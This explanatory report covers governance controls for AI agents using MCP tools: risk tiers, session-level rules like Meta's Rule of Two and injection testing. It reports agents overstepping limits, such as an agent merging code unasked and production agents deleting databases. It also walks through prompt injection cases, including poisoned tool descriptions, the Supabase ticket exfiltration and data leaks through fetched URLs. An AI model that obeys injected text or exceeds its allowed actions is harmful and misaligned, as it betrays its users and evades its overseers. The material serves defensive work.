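# Governance controls for AI agents that can read and write through tools: risk tiers, prompt injection tests and human approval

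## How agents use tools, and why reading and writing together is risky

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools in a loop. When a customer complains about a double charge, a chatbot can only write an answer, but an agent with suitable tools can look up the account, find the second charge and refund it. Each of those steps is a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with stated arguments. Read tools return information without changing anything, while write tools create, change, delete, send, approve or pay for something. Governance controls for agents are the tests, rules and approval steps an organisation uses to decide which tool calls may run.

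Organisations mostly connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that uses this protocol to offer an agent tools, which can connect to an email account, a customer database or a payment system. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month by July 2026, a fourfold increase within the year.

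### One ticket, from the customer to the server and back

Take an invented company whose support agent handles 1,000 tickets a day through four MCP servers. The numbers are invented too.

| Server | What the agent can read | What the agent can do | Writes proposed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal wiki | Help articles and company rules | Nothing further | 0 |
| Customer records | Customers' details and orders | Update a record | 150 |
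| Tickets | Customers' messages | Send a reply | 800 |
| Payments | Nothing | Issue a refund | 50 |

The agent reads 5,000 tool results a day, about five per ticket, and proposes 1,000 writes.

Suppose one ticket is the complaint about a double charge. The company's support application is the host, the program in which the model runs. The client, a connector inside the host, has already requested a list of tools from each server. Each list gives every tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments it accepts. The host gives the model those lists, together with the company's instructions and the task.

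The model then generates a request, for instance to run the look-up tool on the customer-records server with this customer's account number. The client turns the request into a standard `tools/call` message and sends it to the server, which queries the database and returns the record, usually as text. The client adds that text to the model's input, and the model picks its next step. In this case, it reads the wiki page on duplicate charges, then issues a refund through the payments server, then sends a reply through the tickets server. The specification's chapter on this exchange, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), calls this arrangement "model-controlled" because the model can find and call tools on its own.

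The model produces text that names a tool, and ordinary software carries out the request, so the model never touches the database directly. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, therefore treats the host as the security boundary, because the host can check a tool call before passing it on.

### Prompt injection, poisoned descriptions and the confused deputy

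The company's instructions, the tool descriptions, the customer's message and the database record all reach the model as one sequence of text. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", considers this the underlying problem. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models follow instructions in whatever they read and cannot reliably rank those instructions by source. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol made the same point in a March 2026 post on the protocol's blog.

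In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting text where the agent will read it, and the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. The name comes from SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which a database runs text that a visitor typed into a form as if it were a command. The attacker can type the instructions to the agent, which is direct injection, or leave them in a web page, document or email that the agent will later fetch, which is indirect injection. Willison distinguishes both from jailbreaking, in which someone tricks a model into producing material its vendor forbids, and complains that developers who confuse injection with jailbreaking dismiss it as someone else's problem.

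Indirect prompt injection matters most for the invented support agent because tickets arrive through a read tool. Anyone can write to customer support, so an attacker can put instructions for the agent in a ticket without breaking into any system. All 1,000 tickets a day are therefore untrusted content, meaning text that an outsider could have written.

Attackers can also place instructions in tool descriptions, because the model reads those too. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes a demonstration in which researchers connected one client to a trusted server for the messaging service WhatsApp and to a malicious server. Instructions in the malicious server's tool description led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval. That server had shown a harmless description at installation and switched to the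 malicious one only after its second use, so checking the description at installation would not have revealed the attack. Gaire and colleagues add that many clients never show users the full tool definition.

What an injected instruction can achieve depends on the agent's rights. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer rights tricks it into using its broad rights on their behalf. Gaire and colleagues reconstruct a reported case from 2025 that is similar to the invented company's situation. An attacker posing as an ordinary customer filed a support ticket that contained instructions for an AI agent. Human support staff could not have followed them because the database rules barred the support role from the table of secret access tokens the attacker wanted. Later, a developer asked an AI assistant, connected through MCP to the same Supabase database, to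 show the latest ticket. The assistant had a credential that bypassed those rules, and it read the tokens and wrote them into the ticket thread, where the attacker could see them.

In the attack described here, nobody stole a password, and the database did what its permissions allowed. An access check tests whether the caller may read the table, and the assistant had that permission. The check does not identify who prompted the query. A narrower credential would have stopped this theft, which is the lesson Gaire and colleagues draw. But an agent needs some rights to be useful, and an attacker can use whatever rights the agent has.

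### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb for when an agent's borrowed rights let an attacker steal data. The three capabilities are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. An agent that has all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it off. Willison's example of a single server that combines all three was the one for GitHub, the code-hosting site. That server could read public issues (which anyone can file), open private repositories, and publish their contents in a pull request, a proposed code change that others can view.

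More often the three come from different places. The maintainers' March post describes an attack that combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine. The maintainers concluded that risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server". In the invented support agent, for example, the customer-records server holds private data, but strangers can't write to it. The tickets server takes in strangers' text and sends them replies. Each server is fairly low-risk alone, but together they let a stranger submit a ticket asking for another customer's address and receive it in the reply.

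Willison advises people who combine tools for themselves to avoid the trifecta. A company that followed this advice could not have a customer support agent, because the agent's job is to read strangers' messages, consult private records and write back. A company that wants one can only narrow each capability and put checks between them.

An agent can still leak data after its write tools are removed. Suppose the company switches off replies, updates and refunds, and adds a tool that fetches web pages so that the agent can follow links in tickets. This is usually classed as a read tool because it returns a page and changes nothing, but each request also sends the page's address to the site's server. An injected instruction can tell the agent to look up a customer's phone number and then fetch a page on the attacker's site whose address ends in that number. The attacker's server records the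 address, so the attacker has the number before any page comes back. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as a channel for leaking data, including one that only loads an image. He also counts a link that the agent shows to a person who then clicks it.

In 2025 the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming environment (included in Willison's posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"). Instructions in tiny type on a web page led the agent to gather credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out by browsing to a malicious site. A "read-only" tool that can fetch any internet address therefore gives an attacker a way to extract data, while one that reads only a single internal wiki does not. MCP lets a server label its own tools as read-only, but the label is reliable only if the server can be trusted.

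The trifecta describes the conditions for stealing data, but stealing money requires fewer of them. To get a false refund, an attacker needs a ticket that the agent reads and a refund tool that the agent can call, and no private data has to leave the company.

### When nobody is attacking

Agents also do damage by mistake. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, cites production agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Stein attributes this to the agents having tools for irreversible actions. If the agents had only been able to analyse data, the same faulty reasoning would have produced a wrong answer, which someone might have noticed.

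The support agent could mistakenly refund 190 dollars when the customer was owed 19, or update the record of a different customer with the same surname. Screening incoming text for hidden instructions would not catch these errors, because no hidden instructions caused them. A cap on refund size limits both mistaken and fraudulent refunds, because it applies whatever led to the refund. This is the main argument for controlling writes even where an organisation trusts everything its agent reads.

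An agent's accidental errors occur at some rate, but an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it in many more tickets. An error rate measured on ordinary tickets is therefore a poor guide to losses under attack. The distinction between error and attack is not always clear, though. Gaire and colleagues note that a model that invents a tool's parameters can send sensitive data to a public log, causing a breach without an intruder.

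### How common write tools have become

Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, also supplies the most-cited figure on how far agents have moved from reading to writing. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of usage. Stein studied 177,436 tools published on 19,388 public MCP servers in that period, using a language model to sort them into perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (making outside changes). Human checkers agreed with the sorting 81% of the time. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) repeats these usage percentages.

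"Usage" here means downloads, however, and Stein could match download records to only 3,854 of the servers. Downloads measure installations rather than tool calls, and the method counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. A popular browser-control server with twenty action tools would therefore raise the share even if its users called only one of them. Action tools make up 36% of published tools when downloads are ignored. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what companies run every day.

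Even so, among servers from registered companies, the action share of downloads rose from 21% to 71%, largely because of general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Business management, finance and customer service together account for 18% of the tools but only 4% of downloads, so an agent like the one in the invented example belongs to a small part of this market, which software development dominates.

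### What the protocol leaves to the organisation

MCP standardises how an agent connects to a write tool but leaves most questions of permission open. The NSA's May 2026 document, based on the protocol's November 2025 version, identifies three gaps that matter most here.

The first is access control. Tying a session to an identity was optional, and the NSA found that many implementations had no authentication at all. Those that had it often failed to distinguish a caller who may read a record from one who may delete it. On consent, the NSA quoted the protocol's documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." Many products do ask the user before connecting a server or running an action, but an approved server can often gain new capabilities without the user being asked again. The protocol offered basic guidance on logging, and many implementations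 kept no log or only minimal operational data.

The maintainers published a new version of the Model Context Protocol on 28 July 2026, and its biggest changes are to access control. Under the old design, a client opened a session and later requests depended on it. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, explained that this gave companies no clean way to allow or block a single call by one agent on behalf of one user. The new version removes sessions, so each request is independent. According to the release announcement, each web request now includes the tool's name in its header, so a gateway (a service between agents and servers that applies policies) can block refunds, for example, without reading the message body. Servers must reject a request whose header and body disagree. They may also show each caller only the tools its credentials permit.

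Even so, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the official list of changes, does not make authorisation compulsory. The tools chapter requires servers to implement "proper access controls" but does not define them. The new version also drops sessions, which leaves more work to developers. A server that must remember something between calls now gives the model an identifier to send back with later calls, and the maintainers recommend checking the caller's rights each time the server receives it. The security company Akamai says the new version ends session hijacking, but lists this do-it-yourself record-keeping among the new opportunities for abuse.

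The rules on consent have changed less. A server can now pause during a call, return a question such as whether to delete three files, and finish once the client sends the answer. The release-candidate notes on the Model Context Protocol blog add that a server may ask only while it is handling a request, so users no longer get prompts unconnected to one. This helps where a server's author chose to ask. The specification still only recommends, with a "SHOULD" rather than a binding "MUST", that a person be able to refuse a tool call. The Model Context Protocol overview states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the "must" is in lower case, and by the document's own convention only capitalised terms are binding. The overview also retains the sentence that the NSA quoted. Servers should notify subscribed clients when their tools change, but the tools chapter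 does not require asking the user again.

The maintainers have deprecated the protocol's built-in logging feature, which will keep working for at least a year, and point developers to OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring software. The new version specifies the labels that let one trace follow a tool call from the host through the server to the systems behind it. That makes a good audit trail easier to build, but keeping one is again only a recommendation (a "SHOULD"). The invented company could move all four servers to the July version, follow every binding rule in the tools chapter, and still run an agent that pays out 50 refunds a day without asking anyone or keeping an audit log.

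## Sorting servers into risk tiers by what they can read and write

Because the protocol does not specify permissions, each organisation has to decide which servers need which controls. It first lists every server and establishes what each server's tools can do, then assigns risk tiers and attaches controls. A risk tier determines which controls a server, tool or session must have. Tiers save effort, since a company that gave every server its strictest review would spend as much time on a wiki as on a payment system.

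### Listing the servers and their tools

The list has to include servers that no security team has reviewed. According to Microsoft's *Define MCP Server and Tool Approval Policy*, a template for companies that run agents on Microsoft's platform, a server can arrive when Microsoft adds it to its catalogue, an outside vendor publishes it, or an internal team builds it. None of these routes requires a security review by default. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends recording each agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take.

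One entry per server is too coarse, because hosts typically offer the model every tool a server advertises. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that a company that admits a server also admits any tools the server adds later. The invented company's list therefore needs one entry for reading tickets and another for replying to them. Each entry should record whether the tool changes or sends anything, whether the company could undo the change, how sensitive the data is, and who wrote the text the tool returns.

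### What a tool's own labels are worth

The server itself is the quickest source for these facts. MCP defines four tool annotations, optional true-or-false labels a server can attach to each tool.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may delete or overwrite data, not only add to it | True |
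| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with people or systems outside a closed domain | True |

The defaults are deliberately cautious, so clients should assume that an unlabeled tool can change things, destroy data and reach the outside world. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say in their March 2026 post that the labels are most commonly used to decide when to ask the user. For example, a client might run a read-only tool without asking but show a warning before running a destructive one.

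A server can supply false annotations. When the annotations were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant in the discussion, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. The compromise was to keep the annotations, call them all hints, and require clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A company therefore cannot rely on them to assess a server it knows nothing about, which is when it needs them most.

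A company can still use an untrusted label by letting it raise a risk tier but never lower one. Believing an unknown server that wrongly marks a tool as destructive only adds an unnecessary check, whereas believing one that wrongly marks a tool as read-only means skipping a check the company needed. On servers the company runs itself, it can reasonably let labels raise or lower a tier.

Many servers supply no labels. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the labels of 98,291 tools from the remote servers in MCP's official registry that responded. At least one label was set on 74% of the tools, but that share falls to 52.8% without a single publisher that supplied 45% of the tools and set all four labels on every one. A smaller random sample, in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), included 72 servers that labelled every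 tool and 122 that labelled none. A company that applied the cautious defaults strictly would have to treat every tool on those 122 servers as potentially destructive.

An accurate label can also mislead. MCP separates destructive changes from additive ones, so the tickets server's developer could fairly mark the reply tool as non-destructive because it only adds a message. Yet nobody can unsend a reply to a customer. The same goes for a refund, which adds a transaction. Only `openWorldHint` would indicate that either tool reaches someone outside the company.

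Few hosts act on the destructive label by default. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, read the source code of 41 open-source hosts and developer kits to see what happens by default when an agent calls a destructive tool. In 39 of them the destructive label made no difference, and 32 had no approval step. Codex CLI, a terminal coding agent, was the only host that used annotations to decide whether to ask for approval. It runs a non-destructive write without asking only if the tool is also labelled as closed-world, so it would still ask before running a correctly labelled reply tool.

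Yao and colleagues then calculated what would change if hosts asked the user before running any tool that wasn't labeled read-only or non-destructive. They paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications. Under existing defaults, the tool would run without anyone's approval in 60.7% of the pairs, and the stricter rule would cut this to 5.4%. The tools in the remaining pairs were labeled read-only or non-destructive. Some of those labels may be accurate, because the study counted sending messages and moving money as destructive and MCP's definition is narrower. The stricter rule would also interrupt users more often. Among tools that an automatic filter had flagged but closer reading found harmless, the share of pairs in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

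Five proposals for new or related labels were open in March 2026. One, written by GitHub and OpenAI, deals with trust and sensitivity, which the four existing labels barely cover. New labels would help a client detect that a session mixes private data with strangers' text, but they would still be hints.

### Checking a read-only claim

Servers often misdescribe their tools without any bad intent. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers with the tools' code. They found a mismatch in 9.93% of the tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one mismatched tool. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects. One tool was described as converting a PDF file on the user's own machine, but it uploaded the file to an outside service. Another was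 described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on a trading exchange, but its code placed the order directly.

Shi and colleagues attribute many of these cases to ordinary neglect, such as changing the code without updating the description. They studied descriptions, not annotations, but a developer who forgets to update one can easily forget the other. They also found that 8% of servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches, so one false description is a good reason to check the rest of the server.

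The most dependable check is on the credential the server uses. If the company gives the wiki server a token that permits only reading, a hidden delete function will fail however it is labeled. Not every vendor offers such a token. GitLab's *API access control governance for MCP tools*, a proposal on the code-hosting company's public issue tracker, describes tools that carry the user's full privileges. It would replace those privileges with separate read and write permissions for each kind of resource, and it rates access to code repositories as critical.

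A credential limits only what the server can do in the system that issued it. A read-only token for the document store would not have stopped the PDF tool from uploading the file elsewhere. To find that behaviour, someone has to read the server's code or watch the server run.

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a tool that searches a server's source code for risky operations, such as running commands or writing files. The tool can also run the server in an isolated container, send hostile inputs to the server's tools, and record the files, processes and network connections that result. On nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the code search flagged two and missed the seven written in JavaScript, which it could not analyse. The container run flagged all nine.

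That test included no safe servers, so it can't be used to estimate the monitor's false alarm rate. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, including one built to demonstrate outdated software packages, so the monitor was probably detecting general capabilities more than the particular flaw in each server. This matters less for assigning tiers, which depend on what a server can do.

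A trial run shows only what the server does during the trial. The malicious server in the NSA's WhatsApp example showed a harmless description until its second use, so a single run could have missed the change. The invented company should call each tool several times on a copy of its data, compare the data before and after, and look for attempted connections to outside addresses. The results apply only to the version it tested.

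A web-page reader may pass all these checks and still leak data through the addresses it requests. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) handles this by putting the web-page reader in a category of its own, under the same checks as tools that write or act outwardly. It sorts the other 68 tools in AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection, into 44 that only read the user's own data and 24 that write or act outwardly.

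None of this establishes who wrote the text that a tool returns. The tickets server queries one internal database, so its vendor might reasonably label it closed-world, yet strangers write every message in it. Mondaq's *MCP Servers Raise the Stakes for AI Governance* makes the same point about survey responses. A tool's description is often enough to suggest that outsiders might control the text. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), evaluators who saw only the descriptions agreed with an automated system's ratings of attackers' control over the source in 86.7% of cases, and with its ratings of whether the tool cleaned the text first in 76.9%. The company would have to check the code to confirm whether a tool cleans its text.

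### Maryland's three tiers

Maryland has published one of the more detailed schemes. *MCP Server Security* (Bhatt, 2026) sets out the rules of the state's Department of Information Technology, revised in September 2026. State employees and contractors may connect only to servers on an approved list, and the department's security office must review a server before it can be listed.

| Tier | Which servers | Authentication | What forces a new tier |
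|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Local-only | Servers that run on the user's machine and make no network calls | None | Any new network capability |
| 2: Remote, read-only | Remote servers on which every tool is explicitly read-only | OAuth preferred, API key allowed under conditions | Any new tool that is not read-only |
| 3: Enterprise and write-capable | Servers with at least one tool not explicitly read-only, or with confidential or restricted data | OAuth, no exceptions | Already the highest |

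OAuth is a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access and later withdraw it. An API key is a fixed password for programs, and anyone who steals it can use it. Maryland accepts keys in tier 2 only if each belongs to a single user and is kept in an approved secrets store. Each key must also expire within 30 days unless the department can restrict which network addresses may use it. In tier 3, relying on a key disqualifies a server, because the server could not tell whether the owner or an attacker was using the key.

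Three rules make the scheme hard to game. The security office assigns the tier, not the agency that wants the server. If the office cannot confirm that every tool is read-only, the server goes to tier 3, and Bhatt puts the burden of proof on the agency or vendor. When a server gains a capability that its tier does not allow, the office must vet it again before anyone uses the new capability. OpenAI gives similar advice about read-only connectors that gain a write action in an update.

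Bhatt states that a server's tier determines only its authentication requirement, and that every server must meet the other criteria, such as minimum permissions and signed code. Logging rules, however, differ between local and remote servers. A tier 3 server therefore needs a stronger login than a tier 2 server, but no extra injection test or approval step. A local server that can delete files also seems to fit both tier 1, because it makes no network calls, and tier 3, because it has a write tool.

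Under these rules, the invented company would put its wiki in tier 2 and the other three servers in tier 3. These tiers would help it decide how the servers should authenticate callers, but not whether a refund needs more scrutiny than a corrected phone number.

### Cloudflare's four tiers for single tools

Cloudflare, a network and security company, assigns risk tiers to tools instead of servers. *WriteGuard* (Roe-Meschke and Johnson, August 2026) describes the system. At that time, Cloudflare's internal portal connected 27 MCP servers, up from 13 in April. All of them had started out read-only, but employees wanted agents that could also act. The company did not want to rely on confirmation prompts in each employee's software, because programs handle these prompts differently and users can turn them off. It therefore put the controls in a shared layer that intercepts each call before the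 server's own code runs.

WriteGuard has four tiers:

- **Read Only** covers searches and look-ups.
- **Minimal Impact** covers small actions such as adding a reaction or marking a notification as read.
- **Contained Write** covers comments and changes to a single field.
- **Critical** covers merging code, starting a production deployment and deleting records in bulk.

Each tool also has a switch that enables or disables it, and a setting for how to label the agent's work.

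Roe-Meschke and Johnson show how the system handles three tools from the company's GitLab server. An engineer asks an agent to summarise a proposed code change, and the agent calls `get_merge_request`. This tool is Read Only, so WriteGuard passes the call through unchanged. The engineer then asks for comments on the change, and the agent calls `create_mr_note`, a Contained Write. WriteGuard adds a line to the comment identifying the agent, lets the call run, and records the user, tool and outcome in a central log.

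Finally, the agent calls `merge_mr` without being asked. Merging usually triggers a deployment at Cloudflare, and the company wants a person involved, so it has classified the tool as Critical and disabled it. WriteGuard blocks the call and logs the attempt. The agent cannot request approval here, and an engineer who wants the merge has to do it personally.

Because Cloudflare assigns tiers to individual tools, it can treat three tools on one server in three different ways, which Maryland's scheme cannot do. But WriteGuard's tiers reflect only what a tool does, not what the agent has just read. The agent's comment gets the same treatment whether the agent has been reading a colleague's code or a hostile web page. The post's example configuration also classes sending an email as a Contained Write, which may suit a company whose agents mostly write to colleagues but seems too low for a support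 agent that writes to strangers 800 times a day.

### Few schemes tie a tier to tests or approvals

A tier scheme could require servers in the top tier to pass an injection test, or require a person to approve their writes. Few published schemes appear to do either. Neither Maryland nor Cloudflare ties an injection test to a tier. Cloudflare comes closest to requiring human involvement, but its control is to switch a tool off.

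*MCP Server Governance for FSI*, one individual's playbook for financial firms, is the nearest match on testing. It requires a full governance review, a data classification assessment and penetration testing (attempts to break into the system) before a server can enter its enterprise zone, but only a security review for its team zone. Penetration testing could include prompt injection, but a tester could meet the requirement without trying it.

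*MCP Server Security Governance*, from the finance-industry body FINOS, also has three tiers, the first of which is called "Centralized Proxy + Human-in-the-Loop Controls". These tiers describe how elaborate an organisation's controls are, with each building on the one before, and do not sort servers by risk.

Other organisations ask for approvals without using tiers. Defra's *Model Context Protocol*, guidance from the UK's environment department, tells staff trialling MCP never to auto-approve an action. Microsoft says it requires consent before its agents make changes. OpenAI advises companies to classify actions by impact, to require an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers, and to test safeguards with malicious instructions. Microsoft's policy template lists criteria for classifying risk but leaves the customer to define the classes. An organisation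 that wants tiers with specific tests and approvals for each will therefore mostly have to write its own.

### A three-tier rule for the support agent

The invented company could use the following rule, which is an illustration and not an established standard:

- **Tier 1** is read-only access to trusted, non-sensitive content.
- **Tier 3** is any irreversible or outward write, or any write on a server that also returns untrusted content.
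- **Tier 2** is everything else.

A tool that can fetch any web address counts as having outward write access. As in Maryland, a claim that nobody can verify counts as false.

| Server | Deciding facts | Tier | Writes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal wiki | Read-only, written by staff, nothing sensitive | 1 | 0 |
| Customer records | Private data, updates that staff can reverse | 2 | 150 |
| Tickets | Strangers' messages, replies that nobody can recall | 3 | 800 |
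| Payments | Refunds that leave the company | 3 | 50 |

Two of these results depend on facts that could change. The wiki belongs in tier 1 only while staff write all of it. If they start pasting customers' complaints into help articles, the wiki will return text written by strangers and move to tier 2.

The records server stays in tier 2 only if the database keeps old values and strangers cannot write to it. The agent itself could break the second condition by copying a sentence from a stranger's ticket into a customer's notes, where a later session that opens the record would read it. The server would then return untrusted content and offer a write tool, which would put it in tier 3. The company could prevent this by limiting updates to fixed fields such as a postcode or a phone number.

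The last step is to attach controls to each tier. In tier 1, the company might require a read-only credential and a log of calls. In tier 2, it might add an injection test before approval and limits on how much the agent can change. In tier 3, it might also require every write to pass a strict rule outside the model or get a person's approval. Tier 3 already covers 850 of the 1,000 writes the agent proposes each day, too many for a person to approve each one.

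### When servers share a session

The table treats each server as if the agent used it alone, but the support agent uses several on almost every ticket. To find a session's tier, the company can apply the same rule to all the session's tools as though one server offered them.

Together, the records and tickets servers return strangers' messages and can update records, so the combination meets the test for tier 3. A stranger could submit a ticket telling the agent to change the delivery address on someone else's account, which was impossible when the agent had only the records server. The 150 daily updates therefore move from tier 2 to tier 3, which puts all 1,000 writes in tier 3.

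To set a session's tier, the company has to combine the facts about all the tools in it and apply the rule again. Using the highest tier of any server in the session loses information. It works in this case because the tickets server is already in tier 3. But if the company removed the reply tool, the tickets server could only read and would drop to tier 2, the same as the records server. The highest tier in the session would then be 2, even though the stranger could still get the address changed.

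Dangerous combinations mostly form across servers. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers for the three capabilities of the lethal trifecta. Of these, 121 could take in outside content, 149 could reach private data and 89 could send data over a network. Only two could do all three. A review that looked for the full combination on a single server would have flagged only those two, but there are about 1.6 million ways to choose one server for each capability. Most of those sets will never be connected to the same agent, but a server-by-server review cannot find the ones that are.

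*Trivial Trojans* (2025) demonstrated such an attack with an apparently harmless weather server. The server could not query the user's banking server directly, but it could instruct the AI assistant to do so and pass on the result. The user had no immediate way to set a boundary between the two servers.

*MCPHunt* (2026) measured how often data crosses such boundaries when agents use several servers. Across five models, data moved where policy did not allow it in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs. The rate varied more with the type of mechanism that carried the data than with the model. Extra instructions in the prompt cut the rate to as little as 0.3%, but their effect differed between models, so a company that changes models cannot assume it will get the same protection.

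### Choosing between servers, tools and sessions

Tiers for servers are the simplest to run because one decision to approve or reject a server covers everything on it. But they restrict too much, because a single write tool puts every read tool on the server in the higher tier. In the invented company, an employee who only wants the agent to look up an order would face the controls meant for updating one. The company could reduce this problem by giving some agents only the look-up tool and treating that as a separate, read-only server.

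Assigning a tier to each tool avoids this problem but takes more work. Trofimov and Novikov found a median of 11 tools per server, so a company with 27 servers, as Cloudflare had, might have to classify about 300 tools and review them when they change. Tool tiers make the controls more precise, but they do not identify dangerous combinations of tools.

Assigning tiers to sessions does reveal them, and it can also be more lenient. The maintainers' post suggests that a client could treat a session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted content, and tighten approvals from then on. A session in which an employee asks the agent to correct twenty customer records would stay in tier 2 as long as the agent read no tickets. The support agent would face tighter approvals from the first step, because its work starts with reading a ticket, which taints the session.

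Either the client or a gateway that handles all the agent's calls must also keep track of the session. Nothing else can, because the Model Context Protocol no longer has sessions of its own, and a refund request doesn't show the payments server whether the agent has just read a stranger's message.

The invented company can combine these approaches, using server tiers to decide what to approve, tool tiers to decide what each agent may call, and session tiers to decide how closely to check a write. If it has time for only two, it should probably keep the server and session tiers. Without session tiers, it would treat an update to a customer's address as moderate risk even if a stranger was dictating the new address.

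### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule for sessions. It names three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session. If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start a new session with an empty context, it must be supervised by a person or through "another reliable means of validation".

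Meta's main example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends emails. A spam message could contain instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. The developer can block this attack in three ways. They can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. They can run it in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. Or they can let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C.

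An agent can also switch between pairs during a session. It might browse the internet without access to internal systems, then lose its ability to communicate before gaining that access. The switch has to be one-way because the web text stays in the agent's context. It also has to close every outward channel, including tools that fetch web pages.

Unlike the lethal trifecta, Meta's rule also covers false refunds, because changing state is enough to meet property C and access to a sensitive system is enough to meet property B. The support agent has all three properties, so under both Meta's rule and the three-tier rule it should not run unsupervised.

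One objection to the rule is that an agent with only two of the properties can still be dangerous. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the diagram that accompanied the rule labelled every overlap of two properties "Safe". An agent with B and C but no untrusted input could still refund $190 instead of $19, and an agent with A and C but no private data could still send spam. In its text, however, Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and lists spam, agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems it does not solve. This is a fair reply, but it means a company cannot use the rule as its whole risk classification.

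Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, objects that asking a person to confirm actions shifts the burden to the user, which it says is known to fail. Meta partly agrees, citing a user who blindly confirms a warning as an example of how a compliant design can fail, and recommends several layers of defence. It also accepts that human approval works poorly for some agents, such as those that run in the background, and says it is researching automated overseers for them. The objection is a reason not to rely on human approval alone, but it does not show that an agent with all three properties would be safer without it.

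The rule can also be hard to apply because human confirmation appears in it twice. Meta describes a travel assistant that searches the web, holds the user's private information and makes bookings. Meta counts this assistant as having only A and B because a person confirms each booking. However, Meta also requires human approval for an agent with all three properties. The label makes no difference while the confirmation is in place, but a developer who later sees the agent recorded as having two properties could conclude that it needs no supervision and remove the confirmation step to save time.

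The two rules give different results for the payments server. Suppose the finance department uses an agent that reads only internal records and issues refunds. The agent has B and C but not A, so it could run unsupervised under Meta's rule. The three-tier rule keeps the server in tier 3 because a refund is an outward write, no matter who or what prompted it. The three-tier rule is better for a company that worries about mistakes as well as attacks, although it means checking refunds even in sessions that no attacker can reach.

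## Testing for prompt injection before a server is approved

Before the invented company approves a server in tier 2 or 3, it attacks its own agent through that server. A tester plants instructions where the agent will read them, gives the agent an ordinary task, and records whether it carries out the planted instructions. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which it does. This rate estimates how often an attack would work, which the tiers don't measure because they sort servers by the damage an attack could do.

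As with the tiers, the company has to test whole sessions. A test of the payments server alone would probably find nothing, because customers' messages don't reach the agent through it.

### A cheap first pass over the tool descriptions

A language model can first read the tools' descriptions and list the places where outsiders' text might reach the agent. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* describes MCPSEC, a program that does this using only the names, descriptions and argument schemas that a server publishes. For each tool, the program infers the likely source of the data, traces a path from that source to the agent, and rates how much of an attacker's text would reach the agent intact. This costs $1.65 per server on average and doesn't require the server's code or a login. About 16% of the 18,770 servers in MCP's official registry offer only a remote connection, with no public code or package,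 so an outside reviewer may have little to examine besides what the server publishes about its tools.

The researchers tried the program on 177 tools from 20 popular servers. Controlled attacks confirmed that 95 of the tools passed an attacker's text to the model, and the program had flagged 94 of these. But it flagged 143 of the 177 tools, and flagging every tool would have caught all 95. It cleared only 34 tools, including one that was vulnerable. The other 49 flagged tools cannot all be counted as false alarms, because the researchers could not safely attack some of them. After reading the source code, however, evaluators judged about a quarter of the 143 predicted attacks implausible, often because the tool returned only an identifier or a count.

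The program is therefore more useful for finding places to test than for exempting a server from testing. With a simpler prompt, the same model missed 14 of the 95 vulnerable tools, mostly because it treated routine operations on collaboration platforms as trustworthy. MCPSEC checked each returned field and identified some that outsiders can write, such as the biography in a user's profile. A similar check of the invented company's records server might show that customers can fill in a field of their own records, which would invalidate the assumption that keeps the server in tier 2.

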